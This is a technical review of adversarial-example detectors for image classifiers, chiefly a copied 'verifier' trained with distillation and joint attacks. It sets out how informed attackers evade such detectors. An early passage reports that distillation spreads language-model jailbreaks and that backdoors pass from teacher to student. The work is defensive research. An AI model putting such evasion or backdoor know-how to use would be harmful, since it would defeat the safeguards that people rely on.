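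A copy's accuracy doesn't show how much of the original's vulnerability it has inherited. *AERIAL* (2026) compares compressed copies of networks that recognise imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. Copies that stored their numbers with 8 bits largely kept the original's weaknesses to transferred attacks. Removing half of the weights made attacks transfer less well, although clean accuracy and resistance to direct attacks were almost the same. The gradients differed too. They stayed close to the original's in the 8-bit copies and changed much more in the copies with weights removed, which agrees with the linear formula for transfer. These copies were made by compression instead of imitation, but a defender could use the same comparison of gradients to estimate how much a student has inherited.

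*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that ordinary distillation can fail to pass a teacher's robustness to its student, while a method that also matches the two networks' input gradients can preserve it, even between very different architectures. Matching gradients would be a bad idea for a detector whose target is an ordinary, fragile network, because the reference would then respond to small changes just as the target does. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that even among students trained on attacks, the share of attacks on the student that also work on the teacher ranged from 15% to 98%, depending on the teacher.

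More recently, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that distillation made jailbreaks transfer more successfully in all three teacher-student pairs of language models it tested. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from training data that seem unrelated to that trait. Two studies from October 2026 reached different conclusions about whether the student and teacher must come from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions when both came from the same base model. A student from a different base model showed no clear improvement. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, finds that preferences can pass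 between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size and architecture.

Neither result is about small changes to images, but *Beyond Owls* also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If a target passed a backdoor to its student, an attacker could fool both models with the same trigger, without searching for a joint attack. An independently trained reference would not inherit the backdoor from the target, but it could acquire the same one from poisoned training data.

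## A copied verifier trained by distillation and against joint attacks

Students that imitate a fixed target on clean images tend to inherit some of its weaknesses. A defender can try to remove them by also training the student on attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this with a reference, which they call a verifier, that starts as an exact copy of the target. Initially it agrees with the target on every input, so it can't detect any attack. After training, it detects about 43% of the CIFAR-10 attacks aimed at both models. When they removed parts of the training one at a time, they found that nearly all of this improvement depended on training with attacks. Training the verifier to match the target's outputs made little difference to detection.

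### Making attacks on both models

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a ResNet-18 as the target and then froze it. They trained the verifier on images that the target had already trained on. At the start of each update, they built attacks on the target and the current verifier, so the attacks changed as the verifier learned.

For an image with the correct label *y*, the attack picks a wrong label *r* and searches for an altered image that minimises

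CE(target, *r*) − CE(verifier, *y*) + 0.05 · *G*.

The first term moves the target towards the wrong label, and the second moves the verifier away from the correct one. *G* is small when the target's internal activity resembles its activity on genuine images of class *r*. To calculate *G*, the researchers chose up to 256 internal values per class that best separate genuine members from attacks imitating them. They call these patterns activation signatures. The search takes seven gradient steps of 2/255 each, within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

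The second term doesn't quite match the goal of joint fooling, because it rewards any mistake by the verifier, including one that would raise an alarm. For the two altered cat pictures compared earlier, with "truck" as the wrong label and *G* left out, the objective is −4.6 for the picture the models label differently and −1.3 for the picture both label "truck". The training attack minimizes the objective, so it favors the first kind of picture, and the verifier may be trained on too few of the attacks that are most dangerous to the detector.

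### The three parts of the loss

The verifier's loss is

CE(verifier, clean) + 1.5 · CE(verifier, attacked) + 0.5 · KL(target ‖ verifier, clean).

The first term trains the verifier to predict the correct labels of clean images. The second trains it to do the same for attacked images, so a picture of a cat altered to make both models predict "truck" is still labeled a cat. The third is distillation, which matches the verifier's probabilities to the target's on clean images only. Both cross-entropy terms use label smoothing, which trains the verifier toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

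The matching is fairly weak. For a single clean image, and ignoring the smoothing, the sum of the first and third terms is lowest when the verifier's output is two thirds the correct label and one third the target's output. If the target gives a picture of a cat the probabilities (0.10, 0.90, 0), the sum is lowest when the verifier gives (0.70, 0.30, 0). Training therefore still encourages the verifier to disagree with the target where the target is confidently wrong.

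On attacked images, the second term of the loss trains the verifier to give the correct label even though the target misclassifies them, and no term trains the two models to agree. A verifier that minimised all three terms would behave much like the linear reference without stray sensitivity, agreeing with the target on clean data and differing from it under attack.

### The score and its thresholds

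The detector's score is one minus the verifier's probability for the target's predicted label. If the target labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85, whichever label the verifier itself predicts.

Each class has its own threshold, set so that 5% of held-out clean images that the target puts in that class score above it. This prevents a difficult class from producing most of the false alarms. Suppose the verifier is often unsure about cats but rarely about ships, and the thresholds are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "ship". An attack that makes the target answer "ship" evades detection only if the verifier gives "ship" a probability above 0.6, but for "cat" the probability only has to be above 0.1. An attacker who doesn't care which mistake the target makes would choose "cat". The published tests spread the attacks evenly over the ten classes,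 so they don't measure how much an attacker could gain by choosing the class.

The verifier's lower accuracy also makes the thresholds less strict. On a balanced set of clean CIFAR-10 images, the target was right on 93.4% and the verifier on 85.7%, so their labels must have differed on at least 7.7%. Wherever the labels differ, the verifier gives the target's label a probability of at most 0.5, and the score is at least 0.5. The detector flagged only about 5.6% of clean images, so it must accept some images on which the verifier prefers a different label. An attacker can exploit this tolerance.

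### Results against informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes and fewer labelled examples. They used attacks that took the detector into account and kept 1,000 that made the target give a chosen wrong label. The table shows averages over three training runs, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 3.0.

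| Dataset | Target's clean accuracy | Verifier's clean accuracy | False positives | Bypass rate, L∞ | Bypass rate, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 85.7% | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 93.2% | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 73.4% | 68.3% | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Four other detectors did much worse when attacked the same way, with L∞ bypass rates of 97% to 100%. One checks only the target's largest output probability, another combines all its raw output scores, and the other two look for unusual activity inside the target. None of the four has a second classifier trained on joint attacks, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the second model from the benefit of its training.

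The bypass rates are still high for a security system. If one CIFAR-10 input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.8% of alarms would be correct. Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers also report detection at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the verifier caught 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10, 24.8% on SVHN and 29.0% on STL-10. With the same share of attacks, about 2% of CIFAR-10 alarms would be correct.

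Two L∞ attacks that the verifier had not trained on gave almost the same bypass rates as the attack used in training. One adjusts its own step size, and the other starts from a standard collection of attacks and refines the results against the detector. The similar rates suggest that the verifier has not just learned to catch the output of one search method. However, all three attacks use the same norm and budget, and each must produce one chosen wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could try all nine and keep whichever result evades the detector, so the true bypass rate is probably higher than 57%.

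The attack budgets explain part of the detector's apparent failure to generalise to the L2 norm. An L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the L2 budget of 3.0 allows every attack within the L∞ budget, as well as larger ones. STL-10 images are 96 pixels square, so at full size the same L∞ change can have an L2 size of up to 5.2. The L2 budget therefore excludes some attacks that the L∞ budget allows on those images, and fewer L2 attacks than L∞ attacks evaded the detector. Testing CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget below 1.74 would better show how much the norm itself matters.

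The second term of the loss is close to ordinary adversarial training, so the verifier could also serve as a robust classifier on its own. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) used an adversarially trained classifier for comparison in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. It was right on 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and wrong on 53.1% of attacked ones at the same L∞ budget. If nearly every attack on a correctly classified image fools the target in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system, about 53% of attacked images would both fool the target and escape detection. The networks and attacks differ, but the pair doesn't seem clearly safer than a single robust classifier. Its main advantage is that users keep the target's 93% accuracy on clean images, though with a false alarm rate of about 5.6%.

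### Removing attack training

In the ablation on CIFAR-10, the full verifier had an AUC of 81.66% and a bypass rate of 53.8%. Removing the training on joint attacks lowered the AUC to 0.98% and raised the bypass rate to 99.8%. This version was presumably trained only on clean images. The full verifier's figures are slightly better than the averages in the table, probably because the ablation used a single run.

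An AUC of 0.98% means that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one less than 1% of the time. The detector almost always rates the attacked image as less suspicious, which is far worse than random guessing (an AUC of 50%).

This can happen because the attacker optimizes the score directly. The verifier might give "truck" a probability of 0.95 on a clean picture of a truck, for a score of 0.05. The attacker can keep altering a picture of a cat until the verifier gives "truck" 0.999, and the score falls to 0.001. Label smoothing makes this easier because it discourages such high confidence on clean images. A verifier that started as a copy of the target, and has learned only to match it on clean images, probably responds to the attack much as the target does.

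A near-zero AUC mostly shows how far below the detection threshold the attacker could push scores. In principle, reversing the rule to flag unusually low scores would separate clean and adversarial images almost perfectly. But an informed attacker would then stop altering the image once its score looked normal, and almost any score below the original threshold would do.

Attacks can have this effect even when they aren't aimed at the detector. One method Carlini and Wagner tested measures how closely an image's internal features resemble those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images made without targeting this detector looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of theirs.

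The signatures, which give the paper its title, made detection slightly worse. Without them, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Results on SVHN changed in the same direction. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, however, and a single experiment with another architecture, DenseNet121, showed the same trade-off. The signatures may divert the training attacks from searching for inputs that fool the verifier, but the paper doesn't test this.

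### Removing distillation

Without the KL term, the AUC stayed about the same, but the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no numbers for this comparison.

In most designs, a less accurate reference causes more false alarms. Here the thresholds hold the false positive rate near 5% whatever the verifier's accuracy, and nobody uses the verifier's labels, so a loss of accuracy matters only if it raises the bypass rate. The similar AUC suggests that any increase was small. But AUC averages over all false positive rates, so the bypass rates could still differ at a false positive rate near 5%.

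Removing the KL term did not improve detection, which is some evidence against the idea that matching the target's outputs on clean images always gives the reference the target's weaknesses. When training includes attacks, the verifier can apparently match the target on clean images and still respond differently to altered ones. The attack term has three times the weight of the KL term, so the result might not hold if the matching were much stronger.

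Even the gain in clean accuracy may come mostly from extra weight on the clean labels rather than from imitation. The target had already trained on every image in the verifier's training set, so its outputs there were probably close to the correct labels, and matching them would be almost the same as increasing the weight on those labels. The KL term in effect raises the weight on clean images from 1 to 1.5, which equals the weight on attacked images. Without it, attacked images have more weight, and training on attacks often lowers clean accuracy. A verifier with no KL term but a weight of 1.5 on the clean labels would show whether the target's probabilities contribute anything more.

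The ablation also leaves a large part of the coupling in place, because every version of the verifier, including the one trained without distillation, started from the target's weights and had its architecture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not give the same attack training to a verifier with randomly initialized weights or a different architecture.

| Verifier's starting weights | With output matching | Without output matching |
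|---|---|---|
| Copied from the target | Tested | Tested |
| New and random, same architecture | Not tested | Not tested |
| New and random, different architecture | Not tested | Not tested |

A verifier trained from scratch might do better than a copy of the target because it would not have to unlearn the target's weaknesses. It might also do worse, because the copy starts with accurate features and only has to change how it responds to attacks. The comparison would need to give each verifier enough training, since twenty passes through the data at a low learning rate may be enough to adjust a copy but too few to train a new network.

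### Metzen and colleagues' changing attacker

Training a detector against attackers who aim at both models is an older idea. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of a frozen ResNet to output the probability that an input is an attack. This network isn't a reference classifier, because it doesn't label objects and so has no output to match to the target's labels. It still depends on the target, because its only input is the features that the target's earlier layers compute.

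They first trained it on fixed attacks against the target alone. On CIFAR-10, it correctly sorted clean and attacked images more than 90% of the time when the attack had lowered the target's accuracy below 10%. They then built what they call a dynamic adversary, which follows a mixture of two gradients:

(1 − σ) · sign of the target's gradient + σ · sign of the detector's gradient.

The attacker ignores the detector when σ is 0 and the target when σ is 1. With σ at 0.3 and 0.4, the attack reduced the target's accuracy to less than 30% and the detector's to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

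To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues computed new attacks for every batch of training images and drew σ at random each time. Training was stable, even though the detector and the attacker both kept changing and the detector could have forgotten old attacks as it learned new ones. The hardened detector was right more than 70% of the time at every value of σ they tested.

If the test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy means the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 40 percentage points. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10, the difference is about 37 points. But Metzen and colleagues allowed changes of only 1/255 per pixel value, an eighth of the later paper's budget, so their detector faced a much easier task.

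Carlini and Wagner attacked the version trained on fixed attacks. When their attack ignored the detector, the detector caught only 81% of attacks at a false positive rate of 28%, compared with 99% of simpler attacks. When their attack targeted both networks, it defeated the system completely. The average L2 change rose by only 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and remained invisible. The linear formula gives a similar increase for two models with nearly perpendicular weights, although real networks need not follow it.

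Carlini and Wagner also trained two such detectors on separate halves of the data. They found that 84% of the attacks built against one evaded the other, and a stronger version of the attack raised this to 98%. Separate training data therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could build a similar detector. They did not test the hardened detector, so their results don't contradict its 70% accuracy.

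Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hardened detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer inputs that fool both networks, or such inputs may have become irregular and hard to find by following gradients. Only having fewer such inputs would protect against an attacker with a better search method.

### Detectors trained without the target

Yin and colleagues' detector has one network for each class. The network for "truck" is trained to accept genuine trucks and to reject images of other things that an attacker has altered to make it accept them. At test time, the target's label determines which network checks the image, much as it determines which of the verifier's probabilities affects Vashagh and Razavi-Far's score.

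Yin and colleagues started from the case in which the attacker must fool both the detector and the target, then dropped the requirement to fool the target. The training attacks can therefore be any alteration that fools the detector. This makes the training task at least as hard and lets the loss use only images and labels. Apart from any shared starting weights, these networks are the closest example here of independent training combined with attack training.

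On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the first two networks had AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95, even against attacks with 500 steps. These attacks targeted one network at a time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes new attacks on a series of published defences, tested the complete system more severely.

The original joint attack first fooled the target, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. This wasted much of the perturbation budget, because the system uses only the detector for the label the target gives. For each of the nine wrong classes, the improved attack made the target give that label and then attacked the matching detector, and it kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, this reduced the share of images on which the system withstood the attack from 30% to 11%.

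The corresponding share for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is about 30%, after subtracting its false positives, its missed attacks and the target's clean errors from 100%. Their attack tried one wrong class per image, while the improved attack on Yin and colleagues' system tried nine. The 30% is therefore more comparable to the figure for Yin and colleagues' detector before the improved attack, and it does not necessarily favour the copied verifier over independently trained detectors.

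### RADAR and the limits of a near-perfect result

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) present RADAR, which uses a separate full-sized network as its detector. The detector classifies inputs only as "clean" or "attacked". It is not trained to match the target's outputs and shares no layers with the target, which stays unchanged. Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, using the same design for the target and detector in each pair.

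They first trained the detectors on ordinary attacks against the target, then on attacks against both networks, made with the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues, which works on one goal at a time. When it moves the image to fool the detector, it removes the part of the step that lies along the target's gradient, so progress on one goal is less likely to undo progress on the other. The L∞ budget was 16/255.

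The table gives averages over the six designs. Attack success is the share of attacks that fooled both networks at a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | AUC before joint training | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before the joint training, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against attacks designed without regard to it. The detectors did much worse against informed attackers, as the second column shows. As with the copied verifier, most of these attacks looked cleaner to the detectors than clean images did.

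The results after joint training are much better than those of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, even though the attacks had twice the budget, but several details suggest that the attacks were too weak. For one, attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. In a comparison with other detectors, RADAR resisted 99.2% of attacks at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255, which is about three times as large. The joint attack of Chen and colleagues showed the same sign of a poor search.

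As in Rojas's test on SVHN, the informed attacks did worse than some uninformed ones. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the detector's AUC was 0.95 against attacks that ignored it and 1.00 against attacks aimed at it.

A coarse search may be one cause. The step size was 0.03 and the budget about 0.063, so two steps could move a pixel value almost to the limit. If Lapid and colleagues kept that step size for the smaller budgets, a single step could overshoot the smallest one. They also report that the attacker's loss quickly stopped improving after joint training, and interpret this as resilience. It could equally mean that the detector's gradients no longer point towards inputs that would fool it. Smaller steps, several starting points and attacks built on a different detector would help distinguish these explanations.

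The comparison with robust classifiers also suggests that RADAR's reported results are too good. Allowing for 5% false positives, about 1% missed attacks and a clean error of about 7%, RADAR would be robust on roughly 87% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255. By the theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, this implies that a classifier exists that is right on 87% of images at 8/255. The best classifiers in that paper's survey reached only 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. The verifier's figure of about 30% is not suspiciously high by this comparison.

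### Attack training and coupling as separate choices

The three studies that tested a detector with and without training on joint attacks linked the detector to the target in quite different ways. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results against informed attackers.

| Study | Link to the target | Without joint attacks in training | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Copied weights and output matching | AUC 0.01 | AUC 0.82 |
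| Metzen and colleagues | Shared early layers | Accuracy about 50% | Accuracy over 70% |
| Lapid and colleagues | Separate network | AUC 0.13 | AUC 0.98 |

Attack training made a large difference in every row, even if better attacks would reduce the figures in the last column. The low figures in the third column are more reliable, because a successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. In that column, a separate network gave almost no protection by itself, and the copied verifier failed about as badly without attack training. Metzen's and Lapid's detectors do not label objects, so a reference classifier might behave differently. A comparison of coupled and independent references would still have to give both the same attack training. Otherwise, a coupled reference trained on joint attacks could easily beat an independent one that had never seen them, and the advantage would be wrongly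 attributed to the coupling.
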